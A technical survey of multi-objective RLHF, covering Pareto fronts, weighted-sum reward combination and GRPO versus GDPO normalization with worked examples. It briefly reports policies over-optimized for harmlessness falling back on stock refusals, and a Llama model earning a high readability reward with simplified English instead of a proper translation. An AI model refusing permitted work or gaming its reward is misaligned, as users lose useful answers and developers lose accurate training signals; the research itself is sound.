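# Multi-objective RLHF and Pareto-front learning for language models

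## Several rewards and the set of best trade-offs

Multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) methods train a language model on several preference dimensions at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. These dimensions often conflict. A model that answers every request in full will sometimes give out dangerous information, but it will be of little use if it refuses whenever a request looks risky. Pareto-front learning aims to find the set of best available trade-offs, so that a developer or a user can choose among them after training. The idea of such a set comes from older work on optimization with several objectives, and its application to language models builds on ordinary RLHF, which uses a single reward.

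### Training on a single reward

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate written demonstrations. For a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. In reinforcement learning, this assignment is called the model's policy. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) also points out that qualities such as harmlessness or tone are hard to pin down as a single correct response.

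The comparisons are noisy, so RLHF needs some account of how they relate to quality. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and lets the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. A reward model (typically a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs one number) learns these scores by maximizing the probability of the annotators' choices. Since the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the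 data can't determine where zero lies.

In the last stage, the language model learns to earn a high reward without straying far from the reference model, which is the model from which training starts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model shifts probability toward responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, training can push the model toward responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly, or collapse it onto a single high-scoring answer. Developers commonly optimize this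 objective with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

There is a way around both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read that solution backwards. If $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for some reward, then

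$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The optimal policy therefore determines the reward up to a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt, and this term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a classification loss on preference pairs, with the language model itself in the place of the reward model. This is direct preference optimization (DPO).

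### Why one score is not enough

All of this assumes that "better" is one quantity, but a response can easily be better in one respect and worse in another. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had annotators rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the question was how to become a serial killer, one response was complete and well structured, while the other refused and mentioned the legal risks. Annotators ranked the first higher for helpfulness and the second higher for harmlessness. A single label for that pair could have recorded only one of these judgments.

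The conflict also appeared in training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes policies that had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. The suspected cause was that a stock refusal is enough to score very well on prompts designed to elicit harm, and that refusing is easier to learn than being helpful. The partial remedy was to train on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts, which effectively changes the weights on the two objectives. This was possible because the two kinds of data were collected separately. As *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response in one task and the more harmless one in another.

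There is more recent evidence that the conflict already exists in the reward model, before any policy training. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on that same divided dataset, some on the helpfulness half, some on the harmlessness half and some on both. The mixed models often did worse than the specialists. On one set of adversarial comparisons, where the worse response looks superficially helpful, the harmlessness specialists picked the right response 74% of the time, the helpfulness specialists 23% and the mixed models 21%. So the mixed models got almost none of the benefit of the harmlessness data they were trained on. Of the items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got 57% right across helpfulness tasks and 62% across harmlessness tasks. This last measure is severe because it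 compares one model with the combined successes of two. The models also came from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and larger reward models may have enough capacity to keep the two objectives separate.

*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the standard multi-objective set-up. Each response pair has one preference label per objective, and each objective has its own reward model. This keeps the objectives separate until policy training, when the rewards must be combined.

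### Dominance and the Pareto front

With $M$ objectives, each response gets a reward vector $r = (r_1, \dots, r_M)$ with one score per objective. Averaging these vectors over prompts and the policy's responses gives the policy's vector of expected rewards.

A single reward can rank any two policies, but several rewards often cannot, because one policy may be ahead on helpfulness and behind on harmlessness. Some pairs can still be ranked by dominance. One policy dominates another if its expected reward is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no available policy dominates. An outcome off the front can be improved on at least one objective without worsening any other, which is impossible on the front.

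Dominance depends only on how the policies rank on each objective. Bradley-Terry data don't determine the zero point of each reward, but shifting it adds the same constant to every policy's score on that objective, so the ranking doesn't change. Multiplying a reward by a positive factor doesn't change the ranking either, although it matters a great deal when the rewards are added together.

### A running example

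Suppose a prompt makes a request that carries some risk, and only three responses are possible. Response A is a full answer, B is a refusal with an explanation, and C is a vague partial answer. Their reward vectors, in the order (helpful, harmless), are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4). The reference model gives each response a probability of one third.

Response A scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, B scores 0 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and C scores 0.4 on both. No response dominates another, because in every pair each response scores higher on one of the two rewards. If a policy had to give the same response every time, all three would lie on the Pareto front.

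A language model does not have to. It samples its responses, so it can give A half of the time and B the other half, and its expected reward is then

$$\tfrac12 (1, 0) + \tfrac12 (0, 1) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

which is higher than C on both objectives.

| Policy | Helpful | Harmless | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Always C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.10 |
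| Half A, half B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Reference model | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Any mixture that gives A between 40% and 60% of the time, and B otherwise, dominates C, not only the even split. The untrained reference model also dominates C. A policy that ever produces C is off the Pareto front. A and B each earn a total of 1 over the two objectives and C earns only 0.8, so replacing C with some mixture of A and B improves both objectives. Among policies that may randomize, the Pareto front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

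In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) adapt the construction from a 1982 paper by White, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). They caution that mixing two courses of action by flipping a coin may be inappropriate when treating a patient.

The caveat also applies to language models, because (0.5, 0.5) is only an average and each user gets either A or B. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) distinguish people who care about average results over many runs from people who care about each single outcome. Suppose the goal is to maximize the lower of the two scores. If we average the scores first, the mixture gets 0.5 and C gets 0.4, so the mixture is better. If we judge each response separately, A and B each get 0 and C gets 0.4, so C is best. Whether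 C is a bad answer or a sensible compromise therefore depends on whether the developer cares about averages or individual responses. Most multi-objective work on language models reports averages.

### One compromise or a whole front

Choosing a point on the front requires deciding how much each objective counts, usually with a preference vector $w = (w_1, \dots, w_M)$ of non-negative weights that sum to 1. The set of all such vectors is the weight simplex, which is a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) for two objectives and a triangle for three. A scalarization is any rule that turns the reward vector into one number to optimize. The most common one is the weighted sum $w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_M r_M$, called linear scalarization.

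If the weights are known in advance, the task is to find one good compromise, and with a weighted sum this is ordinary RLHF on a new reward. If they are not known, the task is to prepare a set of policies, or one adjustable policy, that can provide a good compromise whatever the weights turn out to be. Roijers and colleagues describe two such cases. The weights may become known only later, as when a transport planner must balance delays against pollution credits whose price changes daily. Or nobody may be able to state the weights, and the decision-makers need to see the alternatives before they choose, because picking from a list of actual trade-offs is much easier than weighing hypothetical ones.

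Some researchers doubt that the second task needs its own methods. Roijers and colleagues cite Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. Even if this is true for a person with settled preferences, the signal may still be unknown at training time. Hayes and colleagues also argue that writing down a scalar reward before training leaves the choice to an engineer, who must guess both the decision-makers' preferences and how the weights will change behavior. Outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights. For a product with one fixed policy, a front mainly helps the engineer make a better-informed guess. It is more valuable when different users want different trade-offs from the same system.

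The distinction between one policy for known weights and a set of policies that covers all weights is older than language models. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trace it to multi-objective optimization and to multi-objective reinforcement learning, its form for sequential decisions. MORLHF later applied the weighted sum to RLHF, using reinforcement learning to train one model for each preference vector. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call the resulting collection of models an empirical front. This front can fall short of the Pareto front because the developer tries only finitely many weights, the reward models are estimates, and the training runs do not reach their optimum. Even with perfect training, it can miss points that no weighted sum would select.

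Papers differ on where they apply the KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues subtract it once from the weighted sum, whereas *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts it from each objective separately. Both methods give the same weighted objective when the weights sum to 1.

### Where methods intervene

A developer can handle the conflict at several stages of this pipeline. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, groups methods by stage: writing candidate responses, evaluating them, and optimizing the model. For training on several rewards, it is more useful to group methods by what they change.

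The simplest option is to combine the scores into one reward, with a weighted sum or a nonlinear function, and leave the rest of RLHF unchanged. Another option is to keep the rewards separate until the update and then combine their gradients, the directions in which each objective would move the model's parameters, so that a step for one objective harms the others less. Tan and colleagues object that strict rules of this kind can stall training at an overly conservative compromise, and their method allows a temporary loss on one objective when the others gain enough. A developer who prefers DPO can change the preference loss. In MODPO, the multi-objective version by Zhou and colleagues, the loss on one objective's preference pairs includes a margin that accounts for the other rewards.

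Training a separate model for each preference vector takes more compute as the number of vectors grows. One alternative is to train one expert model per objective and interpolate between the experts afterward. Another is to train a single policy that takes the preference weights as input and adjusts its behavior accordingly. Lee and colleagues write the weights in plain text at the start of the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The selection of weights used in training affects which trade-offs such a policy learns well. Lee and colleagues found that sampling weights near the middle of the simplex was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humor and helpfulness, the same choice collapsed the front, and sampling near the extremes recovered it.

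## Training on a weighted sum of rewards

MORLHF combines several rewards into a weighted sum and trains on it with ordinary RLHF, which developers already know how to do. It requires a separate training run for each preference vector $w$.

### The procedure

The developer first trains one reward model per objective, using comparisons between responses or, as Zhou and colleagues point out, annotations of single responses. The reward models then stay fixed. The developer chooses a preference vector, and every training step repeats the same four operations:

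1. The current policy samples a response $y$ to each prompt $x$ in a batch.
2. Each reward model scores the response, which gives the reward vector $r(x,y)$.
3. The training code computes the weighted sum $w \cdot r(x,y)$ and subtracts the KL penalty.
4. PPO or a similar algorithm makes responses more likely if they scored better than expected, and less likely if they scored worse.

In the running example with equal weights, the full answer A = (1, 0) and the refusal B = (0, 1) both score 0.5, so the summed reward doesn't distinguish between them. The vague answer C = (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4.

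At the end of the run, the developer saves the model, chooses another $w$ and starts again from the reference model. Every run uses the same reward models but produces another copy of the language model. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives require 11 copies and three require 66.

### From route planning to language models

The weighted sum comes from a general strategy called decomposition, which splits a problem with several objectives into many single-objective problems. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes decomposition as appealing because it usually simplifies the search and makes the work easy to run in parallel.

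Papers on MORLHF usually cite Li, Zhang and Wang (2019), *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-objective Optimization*, for applying deep reinforcement learning to multi-objective problems. They studied a traveling salesman problem in which the route must visit a set of cities while minimizing two quantities, such as tour length and changes in altitude. They spread 100 weight vectors evenly from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and trained a small neural network for each. Since similar weights tend to have similar best tours, each network after the first started from the trained parameters of its neighbor.

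Li and colleagues trained the networks on 40-city problems and then tested them on larger ones. With 200 cities, the networks' solutions dominated a region of objective space about 24% larger than the best result from two standard evolutionary algorithms. With 40 cities, one of those algorithms did slightly better than the networks. Li and colleagues wrote that other rules could replace the weighted sum, and they used the nonlinear Chebyshev rule for one of the competing algorithms because it performed better. *Meta-Learning-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2021) said that recent deep reinforcement learning methods approached such problems by using a weighted sum with evenly spread weight vectors.

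For language models, the usual reference is *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). Wu, Hu and colleagues trained T5-large, a pre-ChatGPT language model, to answer ambiguous factual questions from a set of passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable claims, and missing information. Each kind of error got its own reward model. The relevance model scored roughly every clause, the factuality model every sentence, and the completeness model the whole answer. The training code multiplied each score by its weight and added the result to the reward at the end of the text being scored.

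Wu and colleagues compared this with RLHF on a single reward for overall quality. Annotators rated the new model's answer better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. Having several rewards may not fully explain this modest advantage, because the new rewards were also given more often. In a separate experiment with toxicity as the only objective, scoring each sentence instead of the whole text cut the toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081.

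Their test of the weights is more relevant here. They kept factuality at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3, and changed only the weight on relevance:

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

The first two scores are the shares of text segments in which the reward model detected no error, and the third is a raw score. A higher weight on relevance produced answers that were shorter, less complete and less factual, with less background from the passages. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average length on their development set rose from 102 to 179 because the model copied large amounts of text from the passages.

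The scores in the table come from the same reward models that guided training, so they mainly confirm that training followed the weights. Wu and colleagues also read 30 examples and found the expected pattern in 24. Three settings of one weight are too few to trace a Pareto front, but they make it plausible that a developer can steer a language model by changing the reward weights.

The weights for the three models in this experiment add up to 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The different sums are harmless, because multiplying all the weights by the same number has the same effect as dividing β by it, but they mean the models trained under slightly different effective KL penalties.

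### The policy that training aims for

PPO only approximates the best policy for a given $w$, but the best policy itself has an exact formula. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\, w \cdot r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Now define a policy that multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the weighted reward:

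$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w \cdot r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z_w(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for $w \cdot r(x,y)$ and substituting the result into the sum makes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and what remains is

$$\beta \log Z_w(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w\big)$$

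The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi_w$ is the unique optimum.

For the running example, take β = 0.1 and $w$ = (0.5, 0.5). The reference model gives all three responses the same probability, so only the exponential factors matter:

| Response | $w \cdot r$ | $\exp(w \cdot r / \beta)$ | Probability |
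|---|---|---|---|
| A, full answer | 0.5 | 148.4 | 0.42 |
| B, refusal | 0.5 | 148.4 | 0.42 |
| C, vague answer | 0.4 | 54.6 | 0.16 |

Expected helpfulness is 0.42 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.4, or about 0.48, and expected harmlessness is the same. This is slightly below the Pareto front, where an even mixture of A and B scores (0.5, 0.5), because the KL penalty keeps some probability on C, which the reference model produces a third of the time. With β = 0.01, the policy would almost never produce C, and with β = 1, C would be almost as likely as A.

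The optimum is still efficient among policies equally close to the reference model. If one of them did better on one objective without doing worse on the other, it would have a higher weighted sum for the same penalty, and $\pi_w$ would not be optimal. This argument requires every weight to be positive. Lee and colleagues note that when an objective has zero weight, training can miss an improvement on it that would not worsen the other. For instance, with weights (1, 0) and no KL penalty, A and a response that scored (1, 0.3) would be equally good under the training objective.

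The formula also relates $\pi_w$ to the policies that are optimal for each objective alone. Write $\pi_m$ for the optimum when objective $m$ has all the weight. Since the weights sum to 1, the exponential splits into factors:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m(y \mid x)^{\,w_m}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean of the single-objective optima, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, the helpfulness optimum gives A a probability of 0.997, C 0.0025 and B 0.00005, and the harmlessness optimum swaps the values for A and B. An ordinary average of the two would give C a probability of 0.0025, but the geometric mean gives it 0.16, because A and B are each far less likely than C under one of the two optima. Some methods use this relation to approximate $\pi_w$ by combining the outputs of separately trained models.

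### Weights as exchange rates

The weights set the rate at which training trades one reward for another, so a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness does not mean the model should be "80% helpful". With $w$ = (0.8, 0.2), one unit of helpfulness counts as much as four units of harmlessness, so training will give up as many as four units of harmlessness to gain one of helpfulness. The KL penalty discourages some of these trades.

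Behavior can change much faster than the weights. In the running example with β = 0.1, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) raises the probability of the full answer from 42% to 79%, and at (0.8, 0.2) it reaches 98%. This happens because the ratio between the probabilities of A and B depends exponentially on the difference between their weighted scores, divided by β. A smaller β therefore makes the ratio more sensitive to the weights.

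An exchange rate between rewards is meaningful only if their units are, and preference data don't fully determine those units. The data don't fix a zero point, but this is harmless because adding a constant to every response's score for a prompt leaves $\pi_w$ unchanged. The size of the unit is a harder problem because, in the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently annotators choose one response over the other, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters.

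Suppose annotators nearly always agree on which of two answers is more polite but often disagree on which is more accurate. The politeness reward will then tend to have larger gaps between answers, and equal weights will favor politeness even if everyone thinks accuracy is more important. Normalizing the rewards before adding them changes the tradeoff between the two, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a gain in politeness.

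More is lost when annotators don't judge each objective separately. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) model annotators who compare two alternatives as a whole. An annotator can prefer either one, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because the objectives conflict. A clear preference depends on the sum of the differences between the alternatives over all objectives, and the score for "incomparable" rises as those differences become more uneven.

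Under assumptions that include rewards being linear in known features, a sufficiently varied set of comparisons determines the sum of the rewards. It determines the conflict between them only up to an unknown factor $c$, because an annotator who is sensitive to conflict and faces small conflicts gives the same labels as a less sensitive annotator who faces large ones. With two objectives, the labels also don't determine which reward belongs to which objective. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the rewards fit the labels equally well, so a learned "helpfulness" reward may be a blend of several objectives.

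This changes what the weights do. If we ignore the possible swap of labels, training on the learned rewards of two objectives with weights $w$ is equivalent to training on the true rewards with

$$\tilde{w} = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right) + c\left[\,w - \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right)\right]$$

If $c$ = 0.5, a developer who asks for (0.8, 0.2) gets the policy for (0.65, 0.35), and even a request for (1, 0) yields only the policy for (0.75, 0.25). Equal weights are always safe because they depend only on the sum. With two objectives and $c$ no larger than 1, Drago and colleagues prove that the resulting policies are still optimal for some true weights, though they may not cover the extreme trade-offs. Standard MORLHF avoids the swaps and rotations by collecting labels for each objective separately, which is a good reason to pay for separate labels, but these labels don't determine the exchange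 rate either.

### When the user has different weights

A policy trained for weights $w$ may serve a user with different weights $w'$ poorly. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares such a policy with a system that keeps the reference model's range of responses and picks the best one after learning $w'$. As β shrinks, the trained policy puts nearly all its probability on the best response for $w$, so a user whose best response is different almost never gets it. Gans proves that for small enough β, the trained policy is strictly worse for this user than the other system.

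The table below shows the expected weighted reward when the policy in the running example is trained for the weights (0.8, 0.2). A policy that always gave the best response would earn 0.8 for either user.

| β | User with weights (0.8, 0.2) | User with weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Any policy that sometimes samples a worse response falls short of always picking the best one, even when the weights are right, as the 0.53 in the first row shows. A more informative baseline for the second user is a policy trained for that user, which by symmetry would get the reward in the middle column. Compared with that baseline, the wrong weights reduce the second user's reward by 0.12 at β = 1 and by 0.59 at β = 0.1. So the small-β condition matters mainly because most of the loss then comes from the wrong weights rather than the leftover randomness.

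Different weights don't always lead to this conflict. A is the best response for both (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), so as β approaches zero, a user with one of these weightings loses nothing by using a policy trained for the other.

Gans suggests a larger β as a precaution when the weights are uncertain. In the example, this helps the second user but reduces the first user's reward from 0.79 to 0.53. Picking afterward takes longer because the system must generate and score several candidates for every request. Gans accepts that building one weighting into the model can be the better choice when there is no time for this.

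### Can values be added up?

A weighted sum assumes that values combine additively, so the exchange rate between two objectives stays the same however much of each the model already has, and a large enough gain in one can make up for any loss in the other. Many people would reject this for serious harms. They might accept a little less caution for a more useful answer when the risk is minor, but refuse when the answer could get somebody killed.

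A deeper objection is that people may have no exchange rate between objectives at all. Drago and colleagues draw on the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that forcing a choice on someone who cannot decide between two options violates that person's rationality. They add that von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose utility theory assumes that people can rank any two options, disputed that assumption themselves.

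Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. With equal weights, A and B tie at 0.5, and raising A's helpfulness to 1.05 ranks A first. But a person who couldn't choose between a risky full answer and a safe refusal probably still couldn't after such a small improvement. No single set of weights can represent that person's judgment, because a weighted sum always ranks one option above the other or ties them exactly.

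The objection is stronger as a description of what people value than as advice on training. The model must give A and B some probability, so a developer who doesn't set an exchange rate will still get one through the choice of data or reference model. It is arguably better to choose the rate openly and examine the resulting behavior, or to compare runs with several weights.

Convenience probably explains most of the method's popularity. Zhou and colleagues observe that a weighted sum lets developers reuse the standard RLHF pipeline. They also warn that RLHF is already unstable and inefficient with one reward, and that conflicting objectives and repeated runs make both problems worse. Drago and colleagues let annotators call two options incomparable, but they still use a weighted sum to compute policies from the learned rewards.

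## Reward scale and normalization in weighted sums

In a weighted sum, a reward influences training more when it has a larger weight or when its scores vary more across the model's responses. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights, and their scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The variance of their sum is 1 + 25 = 26, and the second reward contributes 96% of it. The sum has a correlation of 0.98 with the second reward and only 0.20 with the first. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) simulated this case and found that the first reward had a negligible effect on the training signal.

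The same imbalance appears in the gradient. For a single prompt, the gradient of an expected reward is a covariance:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r_k] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(r_k,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. If the scores spread out five times as much and nothing else changes, the gradient is five times as large. If all responses get the same score, the gradient is zero whatever the weight. The influence of reward $k$ on an update is therefore roughly $w_k \sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is its standard deviation across the model's responses to the prompt. To give the two rewards above equal influence, a developer would need weights of about 0.83 and 0.17.

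Ichihara and colleagues saw this effect when they trained small models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. For Sarashina, a Japanese model, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores throughout training. Readability rose from 0.70 to 0.86, while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62, below its level before training. A Llama model answered one request with a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words.

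### Normalizing the sum

These translation models learned with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without this network by sampling a group of $G$ responses, or rollouts, to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. The advantage of response $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

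Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up first and use the total as $r_j$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the total changes the size of the update but not the balance between the rewards, so in the example above the second reward still dominates.

Summing rewards before normalizing them also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a group of two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first response scores 0 on both rewards and the second scores 1 on only one, the totals are (0, 1) and the advantages are (−0.71, 0.71). If the second response scores 1 on both, the totals are (0, 2) but the advantages are the same, so satisfying both objectives gives no stronger a signal than satisfying one.

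Normalizing the weighted sum can also magnify small differences when rewards conflict. In the running example, suppose a group contains one full answer A = (1, 0), one refusal B = (0, 1) and one vague answer C = (0.4, 0.4). Each reward has a standard deviation of 0.50 in this group. With equal weights, the two rewards nearly cancel, and the weighted sums of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 have a standard deviation of only 0.06. Dividing by this standard deviation turns a difference of 0.1 into an advantage gap of 1.7. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) lists this among the reasons why training on summed rewards can become unstable, since the model learns from the small difference even if it is noise.

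### Normalizing each reward first

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced in January 2026, changes the order of operations:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group mean and divide by the group standard deviation. This gives response $j$ an advantage $A_k^{(j)}$ on each reward $k$.
2. Take the weighted sum $A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}$.
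3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch, and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed the first step in 2025, with an unweighted sum. The last step keeps the update size from growing with the number of rewards. Liu and colleagues report that some runs failed to converge without it.

In the example with two binary rewards, GDPO's advantages before the batch step are (−0.71, 0.71) when the second response earns one reward and (−1.41, 1.41) when it earns both. The table below shows the advantages for the group of A, B and C, again with equal weights and before the batch step. In the middle column, every helpfulness score is multiplied by 5, as might happen with a reward model that uses a different scale.

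| Response | GRPO | GRPO, helpfulness × 5 | GDPO, either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full answer | 0.58 | 1.08 | 0.07 |
| B, refusal | 0.58 | −0.89 | 0.07 |
| C, vague answer | −1.15 | −0.20 | −0.13 |

Changing the scale makes GRPO suppress the refusal instead of reinforcing it. The change doesn't affect GDPO, which also keeps the advantages small when the rewards conflict.

Liu and colleagues argue more generally that GDPO preserves distinctions that GRPO loses, and they count how many different advantage values each method can produce. In one of their examples, three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so the totals are all 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, although they say these would be non-zero. The second reward is one minus the first, so the normalized scores are opposites and cancel.

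*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the argument for continuous rewards. If all other responses in a group are held fixed, GRPO gives the remaining response the same advantage for every reward vector with the same weighted sum. This is no longer true if each reward is normalized first, because each standard deviation then depends on the response's own score for that reward. The proof needs at least three responses because, with two, normalization preserves only which one scored higher.

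This many-to-one mapping is probably not a defect. A weighted sum treats responses with equal totals as equally good by design, and it is probably the wrong method for a developer who disagrees. GDPO also reduces each reward vector to one number, so it must give some different vectors the same value too, and which ones depends on the other responses in the group. Its insensitivity to scale and the experimental results are stronger arguments for GDPO.

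### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call external tools, using one reward between −3 and 3 for correct calls and another of 0 or 1 for correct format. Averaged over five runs, the smaller model's accuracy on a standard tool-calling benchmark was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The larger model's accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO.

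Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The rewards (0, 1) and (0, 2) then no longer produce the same advantages, which become ±0.5 and ±1. But the smaller model never learned the format and scored 0% on it. They attribute this to unstable training, though the wider range of the correctness reward may also have contributed.

This task is a weak test of trade-offs, because a model can get both rewards at once. *SAW* (2026) ran GDPO on the same task with weights that changed during training, and the final rewards were about the same as with fixed weights, because the rewards had nearly reached their maximum.

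In the mathematics experiments, three models received two conflicting rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult high-school competition, with accuracy first and the share of responses over the limit second.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
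| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

Both GRPO and GDPO made the models much more concise but somewhat less accurate, with a smaller loss in accuracy under GDPO. GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, which covered three models on five mathematics benchmarks. It had higher accuracy in 10 and tied in one, so the claim that it "consistently outperforms GRPO" is too strong for accuracy.

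The training collapse, which Liu and colleagues call partial, occurred when the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the model learned to stay within the limit in about 100 steps, and its correctness dropped at first. With GRPO, correctness recovered but began to fall again after about 400 steps, while the longest responses in each batch grew sharply. With GDPO, correctness kept rising until training ended at step 500.

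On programming tasks with two rewards, GDPO solved more test cases on all four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer overlong and faulty programs.

Two later ablations changed only the normalization. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without an answer key. One reward measured how many of the model's sampled answers agreed, and the other measured how confident its token predictions were. When they normalized each reward separately, accuracy on grade-school problems peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280. When they added the rewards before normalizing, accuracy peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5%. Adding the rewards first also made the confidence reward's gradient 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement reward's,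 whereas separate normalization made the two comparable.

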